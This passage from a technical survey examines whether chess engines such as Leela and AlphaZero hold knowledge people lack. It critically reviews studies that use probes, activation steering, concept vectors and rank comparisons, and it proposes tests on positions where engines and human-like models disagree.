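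This rules out the simplest patterns, but a large network can store patterns that a small one cannot. The evidence also depends heavily on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the solver has just moved to, usually by capturing the piece there, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the special connection in layer 12 mattered less than the other connections in the same part combined, so it may be specialised for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions, alongside using simpler rules. They do not know exactly how it does this, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

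Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines of play, and reports that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network called BT4. They approximated its layers with many small components, called features, and changed these one at a time to see which moves became more or less likely. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position overlapped by only 7%. They conclude that the network works on candidate moves in parallel. But the overlap would also be low if the network used separate patterns for separate moves, so this result does not show whether it relies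 on patterns or looks ahead.

The main example from Lin and colleagues supports both sides. White can give checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues changed a feature so that a black rook seemed to defend h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The network was therefore using information about which pieces defend which squares. But removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. A program that reliably looked even one move ahead would find the checkmate with or without that pawn.

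The evidence best fits a network that combines pattern recognition with some short, unreliable look-ahead. Almost all of this evidence comes from tactical puzzles, so we can infer little from it about quiet moves such as AlphaZero's Qc1.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can also work out the right move and still rank another move first in its final policy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, and reads off the move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the solution appeared at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The paper calls these forgotten puzzles. About 87% of them involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network's final choice was a quiet move.

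The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the solver's second move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. They shifted the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had missed before and fail 129 that it had solved.

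A bolder network will naturally do better on puzzles full of sacrifices, so better results on them do not show that the preference for safety is a fault. That preference may well be useful in ordinary games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their network further on puzzles alone, it improved more at tactics than any other version they tried, but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

Forgotten puzzles show that a low policy probability in the search-budget test does not prove that the network needed search. The value output can be used as a second check. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the policy's move. Evaluating the position after every legal move would therefore recover many of these solutions with only one move of search.

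Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela at different search budgets. With enough search it solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search than it did when they took the policy from the second-to-last layer. Some of the search was therefore spent undoing the last layer's choice, and a plot of preference against search budget would have made this correction look like calculation.

### What to record for each position

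A disagreement set needs several measurements for each position, because any one of them can mislead:

| Measurement | Points to knowledge | Points to calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and rank of the engine's move in one pass | First choice or a near miss | Far down the list |
| Network's evaluation after each legal move, without search | Engine's move comes out best | Another move comes out best |
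| Budget from which the engine's move stays on top | Small | Large |
| Search needed once the move is on the board | Little | A great deal |
| Exact moves needed afterwards | Few | Many |
| Effect of more thinking time on people | They still miss the move | They find it more often |

A move can reasonably count as a near miss if its probability is at least 5%. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their network further through self-play, it learned to solve puzzles whose solutions it had ranked second or third, but none whose solutions it had initially given a probability below about 5%. This limit comes from one network and one kind of training, so the record should include the probability itself.

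Varying players' thinking time is the human version of the search-budget test. Game records with clock times provide rough evidence, but players think longest in difficult positions, so a fair comparison would give similar players the same position with different time limits.

The record must also include the exact network and settings, and whether the network received the earlier positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues found that changing these earlier positions sometimes altered Leela's output greatly for no clear reason, and they retrained the network to ignore the history. If the history differs between search budgets, a change in preference may be due to the history rather than the search.

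It would help to pair each position with a copy that differs in one detail, chosen so that Leela's move changes but Maia's prediction of the human move hardly does. Jenner and colleagues made similar pairs using a small network instead of Maia. If the detail matters because of a long forced line, the position is mainly about calculation. If the detail affects Leela's choice in a single pass through the network, without search, and no such line explains the effect, it is a good place to start looking for knowledge in the network.

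## What do probes find inside the network, and what can they miss?

In some disagreement positions, the engine's network ranks the better move first in a single pass, but people miss it. Researchers can use probes to look for familiar chess ideas in the network's activations in these positions. Probes find many such ideas, but the network may not use them. A probe can also miss an idea that is present in a form it cannot read.

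### How researchers train and score a probe

Training a probe starts with a rule that gives every position a number. For the rule "the player to move has both bishops", the number is 1 if this is true and 0 if it is not. For mobility, it is a score for how freely the pieces can move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* uses 93 rules from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, plus 116 that its researchers programmed themselves.

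The network stays fixed while the probe learns a weight w for each activation z and a constant b. Its prediction is

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no rule, a further function turns g into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (g − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The λ term penalises large weights. It pushes most of them to zero, which makes it harder for a probe with 16,384 weights to memorise its training positions. Researchers also keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute whether a queen is in danger from the locations of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

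The score comes from positions that the probe has not seen. For rules with a range of values, it is usually

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no properties, researchers use equal numbers of positions with and without the property, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

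A high score means that a simple formula can read the property from that layer. It does not mean that the network added information, since the board already contains all the information about the position. Researchers therefore compare the score with those of probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. If a layer scores clearly better than all three, the network's computation has made the property easier to read.

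A probe may detect something that merely accompanies a property rather than the property itself. A probe for "the queen can be captured" might detect a queen exchange in progress, because the two often occur together. Labels can also contain opinions. Stockfish's score for threats depends on which threats exist and on how much its programmers thought each one mattered, so if a probe predicts this score poorly, AlphaZero could still be detecting the same threats but weighing them differently.

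People define every concept that a probe tests for, so probes can at best show where those concepts fail to explain what the network does.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The AlphaZero researchers took positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive. They trained a separate probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps. Probes for many concepts did poorly until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

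Probes at layer 10 predicted Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from training step 64,000 onwards. Other probes detected whether the player to move was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced checkmate in one move. The probe for the checkmate threat kept improving through the layers, which suggests that the network calculates at least one opposing move ahead.

Some probes failed, and many of the weakest results were for concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The researchers suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights partly explains this, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs many weights to track them all.

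The scores for many concepts rose through the early layers and levelled off after about layer 10. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* suggests this may be because the later layers choose the move or compute features that are not on the list of concepts. Those features could include machine-only knowledge, if there is any, but these probes cannot find it.

For a few concepts, including threats and the balance of material, probe scores peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

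The researchers also did the reverse and predicted AlphaZero's value from six Stockfish scores for human concepts: material, imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces), king safety, mobility, space and threats. Material began to matter at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Space began to matter late and had little weight, while imbalance contributed almost nothing. In a separate test that used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn for each piece.

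Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, saw a similar order when he studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions, before seeing these results. He found that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

The weights rank the six concepts, but they do not show how much of AlphaZero's value the concepts leave unexplained. Measuring that requires testing the formula's fit on new positions. The r² of 0.75 does not measure this fit, because it describes how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score. A large unexplained part would not have to be superhuman knowledge. The formula adds up six weighted numbers and squeezes the total into the range of possible values, so it omits every human idea outside those six. It also omits most ways in which ideas depend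 on each other, such as an open file mattering more when the king is exposed.

A probe's errors can be more informative than its average score. The researchers examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a score much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before evaluating, so its evaluation can ignore a queen that will be captured partway through an exchange. AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account. The mismatch came from how the two engines search rather than from different views of chess, and some disagreements between an engine and a human-like model could have similarly mundane causes.

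### Do the deeper layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the 18-layer, 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They could read human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but usually with only 50% to 65% by layer 15. They infer that representations become more "alien" in the deeper layers, which they credit with the network's playing strength.

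They took their standard positions for six strategic themes from the Strategic Test Suite, in which experts had sorted 1,500 positions by theme. They also built 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement, so memorised openings don't help. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 40 positions for each theme.

These results come from one of the paper's three methods, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates positions with a theme from positions without it. The training positions in both columns came from standard chess.

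| Theme | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

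The drop ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across all three methods and six themes. Only four of the 18 drops reach 10 points, although the paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%.

The sample is also small. If a test uses 40 positions with a theme and 40 without it, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of nearly five points, so most of the individual drops could be chance. All 18 results fell, which makes some real drop likely, but the results are not independent because the methods share positions. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on Chess960 alone, five-fold cross-validation left at most 192 positions for training, 32 of them with the theme. That is very little for a probe with 1,024 activations as input. The smallest training set in the AlphaZero study had 50,363 positions.

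The labels are less exact than labels a program computes from rules. Experts chose each position as a clear example of one theme, but a position chosen for its knight outpost may well contain an open file too. If it then serves as an example without open files, a probe that correctly detects the file will be marked wrong. Control of the centre and pawn play in the centre are especially hard to distinguish. The study does not report how often two experts agreed on a label.

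A drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 may also come from the probe itself. The probe was trained to detect a theme from activations in standard positions, and unfamiliar arrangements of pieces can change those activations even if the network still represents the theme. The network does play Chess960 much worse than standard chess, which fits the claim that it relies on memorised patterns, but the probe results alone are not enough to establish that claim.

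The fall in the deeper layers is larger than the drop on Chess960 and appears with all three methods, so it is probably real. "Alien" is only one of several explanations for it:

- **The early layers still resemble the board.** Many themes can be guessed from where the pieces stand. Lomasov and colleagues do not report probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, so the high early accuracy may owe little to human-like concepts.
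- **The probes look in one place.** The network splits its input into 79 tokens, and two of the methods read only the token at which it scores its chosen move. Near the output, that token may hold little except the score.
- **The information may be there in a nonlinear form.** Two of the methods can read only weighted sums, as in the AlphaZero study.

The third method was a small neural network that takes all 79 tokens as input, which could in principle settle the last two points. But its accuracy on standard chess was only 57% to 67%, well below the simpler methods. It could have matched logistic regression by computing the same function, so its lower accuracy must be due to how it was trained or to having too few positions.

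The study also compares layers of one network rather than networks of different strengths, so it cannot show that human concepts become harder to read as networks get stronger. The AlphaZero results are better evidence on this question, but they are mixed. Most concepts became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, while Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read at first and then harder.

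A better test would use the same labels and probes on Maia-3, which learned to imitate people. If human concepts also fade in its later layers, then fading is a normal part of turning a position into a move and not evidence that an engine thinks differently from people.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A concept that a probe can read from the network may not affect the move the network chooses. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Dumb* with Maia-2, the human-like model that takes the players' ratings as input. When Maia-2 blunders while imitating a weak player, it may not represent the threat on the board, or it may represent the threat and still choose the blunder.

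They collected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest of its 11 rating settings but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. A blunder here is a move that lowers win probability by more than ten percentage points. Changing the setting leaves the position and the network's weights the same, so any difference in the activations must come from the rating.

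They labelled positions for 172 concepts that a program can compute from the current board. 128 of these concern single squares, such as whether White's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, open files, possible captures, and king and queen safety. For each concept, they collected up to 10,000 positions, half with the concept and half without. They trained separate probes for each setting on 70% of these positions and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

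The probes were right 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly depended on the rating setting. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes also worked at settings they had not been trained on. Those trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

Maia-2's design partly explains this stability. The network first processes the board without the rating. Two later blocks use the rating to select which board features to combine, and add the results to the existing activations without erasing them. Simple facts, such as how many pieces attack e5, can therefore reach the probes at every rating setting. Probing the activations before the rating enters would show how much of the 96% was already present at that stage.

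Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the information was good enough to choose better moves. They kept everything in Maia-2 fixed except the last layer, which turns activations into moves, and retrained that layer separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the improvement did not require training on the weak-player activations.

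In a further test, they left the last layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, while the probes' accuracy barely changed.

These gains do not mean that Maia-2 became a stronger player in general. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that the model gets wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest, and they trained each new last layer on positions where one known concept was the key to the best move. On positions that depended on other concepts, the new layers mostly did worse than the original. But the experiment shows that the activations behind the blunders contained enough information to find most of the best moves.

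So Maia may have the relevant concept even when it misses an engine's move, and Leela's activations may encode king safety even when king safety did not decide its move. The result also fits Schut and colleagues' conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which ideas it applies in which positions.

We can't assume the result applies to people, because a single network learned from players of every strength and has to store what strong players know even when it imitates a weak one. A real 1100-rated player may never have learned the concept. The result also comes from positions where the gap closes as ratings rise, while the best candidates for machine-only knowledge are positions where the gap persists.

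### Skill and depth in Maia-3

In the preprint *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) asked which layers a human-like model relies on as its rating setting changes. The model is a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which move information between squares.

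Litman did not train probes. He removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects

over all 128 heads. He measured it for forks that attack the king and queen at once, at every hundred rating points from 700 to 2500.

The average depth rose at every step for all four types of piece he tested. Over the whole range, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. Roughly half to two thirds of the increase came below a rating of 1100. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount throughout, while the contribution of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to 30% of the total effect on knight forks.

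Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the model became less likely to play them as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a good move alone does not explain the increase. The increase was similar for puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves, which makes it hard to interpret the extra depth as looking further ahead.

Removing attention heads tests what affects the move, which probes cannot do, but it does not test the other half of each layer. The study also compares one human-like model with itself, and most of the change occurs among weak players, so it provides little evidence about how an engine differs from a master. It is still a reason to probe every layer, because a probe at one fixed depth could miss a change in where the network uses a concept.

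### A direct test on disagreement positions

None of these studies separates positions where people find the engine's move from positions where they miss it. A researcher with a checked disagreement set could make that comparison. One way to do it uses Leela as the engine, because its network is open to inspection, and Maia-3 as the human-like model:

1. Keep the disagreement positions where Leela's policy already ranks the engine's move first. Probes on a single pass cannot explain a choice that came from search.
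2. Match each one with a position where Leela and Maia-3 choose the same move. The two should be similar in material, stage of the game, number of legal moves and stake, and in whether the engine's move is a capture, a check or a retreat. In the agreement position, the stake is the gap to the next most likely human move.
3. Train probes for a long list of human concepts on other agreement positions, at every layer.
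4. Test the probes on both halves of each matched pair.
5. Test whether the concepts predict which of two moves Leela prefers.

For the last step, the researcher plays each move on the board and reads the concepts from Leela's activations in the new position, always from the point of view of the player who moved. A simple model of Leela's choice is then

P(Leela prefers a to b) = σ( v₁ · [c₁(a) − c₁(b)] + v₂ · [c₂(a) − c₂(b)] + … )

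Here c₁(a) is the probe's reading of concept 1 after move a, v₁ is the weight of that concept in Leela's choice, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Weights fitted on agreement positions will partly reflect human preferences, because Leela's favourite move there is also the human favourite. In disagreement positions, this model will therefore tend to pick the human move and fail to predict Leela's, even if Leela uses only human ideas. The researcher should fit a second set of weights on some of the disagreement positions and test it on the others.

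To illustrate the difference with two concepts, suppose a rook capture improves the attack on the king by 2 and leaves piece activity unchanged, while a queen retreat weakens the attack by 1 and improves activity by 1.

| Weights fitted on | Attack | Activity | Capture's total | Retreat's total | Probability of the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement positions | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 10% |
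| Disagreement positions | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 71% |

The weights from positions where the engine and people agree predict the capture. The new weights predict the retreat using the same two human concepts, so the engine would differ from people here only in how much weight it gives each concept.

The researcher should also run the probes on Maia-3 in the same positions. If its probes also get worse on disagreement positions, those positions are probably just unusual, and a similar decline in Leela would mean little.

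The test does not need a huge number of positions. If the concepts predict 80% of Leela's choices in agreement positions and 75% in disagreement positions, about 560 positions of each kind are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. Detecting a drop from 80% to 78% by the same standard takes about 3,300 of each kind, and rare concepts will need more.

### What the possible results would show

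| Result on disagreement positions | Most likely meaning | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Probes get worse in both Leela and Maia-3 | The positions are unlike the training positions | Anything about what the engine knows |
| Probes get worse in Leela only | Leela represents the concepts differently there | That the concepts are missing, since they may be in nonlinear form |
| Probes work, and the old weights predict Leela's choice | Leela applies familiar ideas as usual, perhaps more accurately than people | That Leela actually uses those ideas to choose |
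| Probes work, but only new weights predict the choice | Leela gives familiar ideas different priorities | That people could learn the new priorities |
| Probes work, but no weights predict the choice | The listed concepts, simply added up, are not enough | That the rest is machine-only knowledge |

The last result would attract the most attention, but it calls for the most caution because it could have other explanations. The list may lack a concept that every master knows. The concepts may also matter only in combination, as they did in the study of Maia and Leela as a team, where a linear model of human-named features failed and a deep network with the same features partly succeeded. The network may also have looked a few moves ahead. Researchers would have to add concepts, allow combinations and test for look-ahead before suggesting that the engine contains knowledge people lack. Even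 then, they would learn only where to look for the missing idea. To find it, they would need a method that doesn't require labels, such as the one Schut and colleagues developed.

If the concepts do predict the choice, the next step is to test whether changing them changes the choice. One could shift Leela's activations along the probe's direction for king safety and check whether its preference moves from the retreat to the capture, with random shifts of the same size as a control. The AlphaZero researchers warn that such changes can push a network into states that never occur in play, where its output means little, so small shifts are safer.

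Nobody appears to have run this test. Jiao and colleagues come closest, but they compare Maia-2 with itself and do not probe an engine. Their 172 concepts would be a good starting list, but they all describe the current board. AlphaZero's Qc1 was part of a plan to regroup over several moves, and a list without plans would probably fail to predict it, even if a grandmaster would find the plan familiar. Labels for plans are harder to write, but possible. For example, the probe that found where the solver's second move would land in Leela's puzzles took its labels from the known solutions.

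## Can ideas without human names be extracted from the engine?

A probe can only find ideas that somebody has already named. To look for unnamed ideas, Schut and colleagues compared good and bad plans inside AlphaZero and searched for a direction in its activations that separates the two. They call this direction a concept vector. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant.

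*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already split the network's activations into recurring factors without using labels, and found several that people could interpret. But as Schut and colleagues point out, that work did not consider search, sequences of moves or new concepts.

### From two lines of play to one vector

Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from many different openings. They kept 3,974 positions where the policies of the final version and an earlier version preferred different moves. The earlier version, from training step 512,000, was 75 Elo points weaker.

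In each position, AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from the same tree. An inferior line had to fall short by at least 0.20 in estimated value or 10% in number of visits, because a choice between nearly equal lines may be arbitrary.

They assume that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because of some concept, and that a weighted sum of activations can detect this concept. They then look for the weights by solving this problem:

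minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T − 5

- **v** is the concept vector, with one weight for each of the layer's d activations.
- **z⁺(t)** is the list of activations after t single moves of the chosen line.
- **z⁻(t, j)** is the same list for an inferior line that leaves the chosen line at step j.
- **v · z** is the weighted sum of the activations, which serves as the position's score for the concept.
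- **T** is the length of the lines, either 5 or 10 single moves.

The inequalities require the chosen line to score at least as high as the inferior ones at every step. If AlphaZero chose the line to prevent something, the method reverses the inequalities. It tries to leave out irrelevant information by minimising the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution. If every weight is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, and the total cannot be smaller. A working version needs an extra condition, such as requiring the chosen line to score higher by at least 1. In this invented example with three activations, the table shows the chosen line's activation minus the inferior line's:

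| Step | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at all three steps. The best solution gives it a weight of 2.5, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, and gives the other two a weight of zero.

The real vector in layer 19 has 16,384 weights, but the lines from one starting position give at most about 60 inequalities. With so few conditions, some vector will almost always fit, whatever AlphaZero's reason for choosing the line. A fit is therefore weak evidence of that reason until the vector also works in other positions.

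A fitted vector may also represent something too general, such as "my position is good". Chosen lines lead to positions that AlphaZero rates more highly, so such a vector would satisfy many of the inequalities. This problem mainly affects vectors fitted to only one player's turns. AlphaZero's network represents each position from the viewpoint of the side to move, so a position that is good for one player counts as bad on the opponent's turn. Schut and colleagues fitted some vectors to one player's turns and others to both players' turns.

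They first tested the method on ideas that people had already labelled. In layer 19, the inequalities held in 99% of test cases for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, and 76% for terms in Stockfish's evaluation. A random vector would score about 50%. Shifting AlphaZero's activations slightly towards a theme's vector also helped its policy solve more puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors produced larger improvements.

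The method can therefore recover an idea when people have already grouped the positions that contain it. Nobody has grouped the positions for an unnamed idea, so Schut and colleagues needed filters to discard vectors that fit only one position or describe something people already know.

### Can another network learn the idea?

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the vector's inequalities also hold, which they call prototypes. They split these at random into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and the final version was the teacher. Training reduced the difference between their policies:

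sum over training positions and moves of π_teacher(m) · log(π_teacher(m) / π_student(m))

This sum is zero when the student gives every move the same probability as the teacher. The test measured how often both gave the highest probability to the same move in new prototypes.

Schut and colleagues chose as the student the latest version that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They attribute the figure to the 20% rule, so many candidates may have been removed because no version qualified as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

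In the reported results, the student comes from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher as often as a version with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But AlphaZero was still a crude player at that stage, as Kramnik found when he studied its games. A student at that level has plenty of ordinary chess to learn, so its progress does not show that the prototypes contained advanced knowledge.

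Students taught with prototypes learned faster than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also did better when tested on random positions, so the prototypes must have been better lessons in general. Only the additional gain on the concept's own test positions is evidence of a specific idea.

Even that gain does not show that the prototypes contain only one idea, because the student learns only to copy moves, without access to the vector. A set of positions that mixed two related ideas could be just as easy to learn.

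### Is the idea missing from human games?

The second filter brings in human games. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the AlphaZero network. From each set of activations they calculated basis vectors, the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k basis vectors of each kind:

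novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + β_k h_k)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γ_k a_k)‖²

Here h₁, h₂, … are the basis vectors from human games, a₁, a₂, … are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best-fit weights. The first term is the error with the human basis, and the second is the error with the AlphaZero basis. A concept passed only if the AlphaZero basis gave the smaller error for every k tested.

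The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

If both kinds of games described the vectors equally well, at most about half should pass by chance, so the 73% pass rate probably reflects a real difference. But the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so those games have an advantage in rebuilding them. Extracting vectors from positions in human games with the same method would show how large this advantage is. If far fewer of those vectors passed, the filter would mainly be detecting where the positions came from.

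A familiar idea can also pass the filter if AlphaZero uses it more often than people do. The filter covers only positions that occurred on the board, so it misses ideas that a grandmaster considered and rejected.

### Does a higher rank mean more concepts?

Schut and colleagues also compared the two kinds of games as a whole. They calculated the rank of the activations in several layers, using 17,184 positions from each source. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of lists, so a list that is the sum of two others in the set adds nothing to it.

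| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last layer before policy and value separate) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat this number of directions, the rank, as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and see the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. They recognise that more varied positions could also raise the rank, but argue that the input would then have a higher rank too. The input's rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

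The input rank is a weak test of variety. A single board allows 736 combinations of piece and square, because each of the ten kinds of non-pawn piece (counting colours) can stand on 64 squares and each colour of pawn on 48. Ranks of 730 and 728 therefore suggest that both samples had nearly reached the limit for a single board. Near that limit, even unusual new arrangements of the same pieces hardly raise the rank.

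A new arrangement of familiar pieces can raise the rank deeper in the network even when it doesn't raise the rank of the input. Suppose the input has two entries, one for a knight on f5 and one for a rook on h1. Human games contain positions with only the knight, (1, 0), and only the rook, (0, 1). AlphaZero's games also contain a position with both, (1, 1). The input rank is 2 with or without this position, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two. Now suppose the network calculates a third number that is 1 only when both pieces are present. The human positions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2, while AlphaZero's additional position becomes (1, 1, 1) and raises the rank to 3.

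The comparison therefore shows that AlphaZero's games lead to different activations than grandmaster games, but not whether new concepts or different positions cause the difference. Games between beginners would be a useful control. Beginners don't know more concepts than grandmasters, so if their games also produced activations with a higher rank, a higher rank would not be enough to show new concepts.

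The rank may also depend on the sample. Schut and colleagues chose 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions would not cap the rank. Another thousand grandmaster games might still add new directions. Repeating the calculation with samples of different sizes would show whether the difference of 412 is stable.

### Does one vector stand for one idea?

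Schut and colleagues describe two prototypes of one concept in detail. In the first, developing a bishop to e3 is a natural move for White, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes a black pawn to h6 and then retreats to e3. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better there because the pawn's move to h6 has weakened Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

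In the second prototype, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move Qd2 and later pushes the pawn in front of its own king to b4. Schut and colleagues see a common pattern of improving the pieces, restricting the opponent and using tactics for long-term gains. But they admit it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common or why they form a distinct concept.

To relate new concepts to known ones, Schut and colleagues built a graph that links two concepts if the presence of one helps predict the presence of the other. The concept above is linked to gaining space and recapturing material. But the preprint reports that 29% of all possible links are present, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. As a check, the researchers taught students one concept and tested them on others. The students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links do contain some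 information.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) discusses how broad a description of a machine concept should be. A very broad description might be that AlphaZero gives up material for a positional advantage. Any strong player would understand that but would not learn from it when to do the same. A very precise description might fit only a handful of positions, and the vector does not determine which level of detail is right.

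### What a human-like model would change

Schut and colleagues chose their positions by comparing two engines, and people entered only through the novelty filter. A human-like model could bring people into every step:

| Step | Schut and colleagues | With a human-like model |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Two versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves | The human-like model gives the engine's move a low probability |
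| Inferior line | One that AlphaZero's search rated lower | One that begins with the most likely human move |
| Student | An earlier version of AlphaZero | The human-like model |
| Novelty | Compare AlphaZero's games with human games | Also check that the human-like model misses the engine's move in new prototypes |

The change to the inferior line matters most. At present the vector separates AlphaZero's choice from alternatives in its search, including some that no person would play. If the human move were the alternative, the vector would separate the engine's choices from people's. The engine's network would still have to process both lines, because the vector is defined on its activations.

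The researcher must also decide whether the engine or the human-like model plays the rest of the human line. Using the engine isolates a single human decision, while later mistakes by the human-like model may hide why the first move was worse.

This version could fail in a new way because Maia captures and gives check more often than Leela, so the simplest vector might only separate quiet moves from forcing ones. To prevent this, some comparisons should pair the engine's move with a human move of the same type. For example, both could be quiet queen moves.

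A human-like model would also be a better student than the AlphaZero checkpoint from step 16,000, because it already has ordinary human chess knowledge. The same method could train Maia's policy, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues based Maia on AlphaZero's design. But fast learning wouldn't show that the idea was new to the student. Like Maia-2 when Jiao and colleagues retrained only its last layer, the student may already have had the idea without using it.

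### Many features at once

Solving a separate problem for each position produces thousands of vectors, most of them useless. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from many positions together. It approximates each list of activations h as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is its strength in the position. Training minimises

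‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

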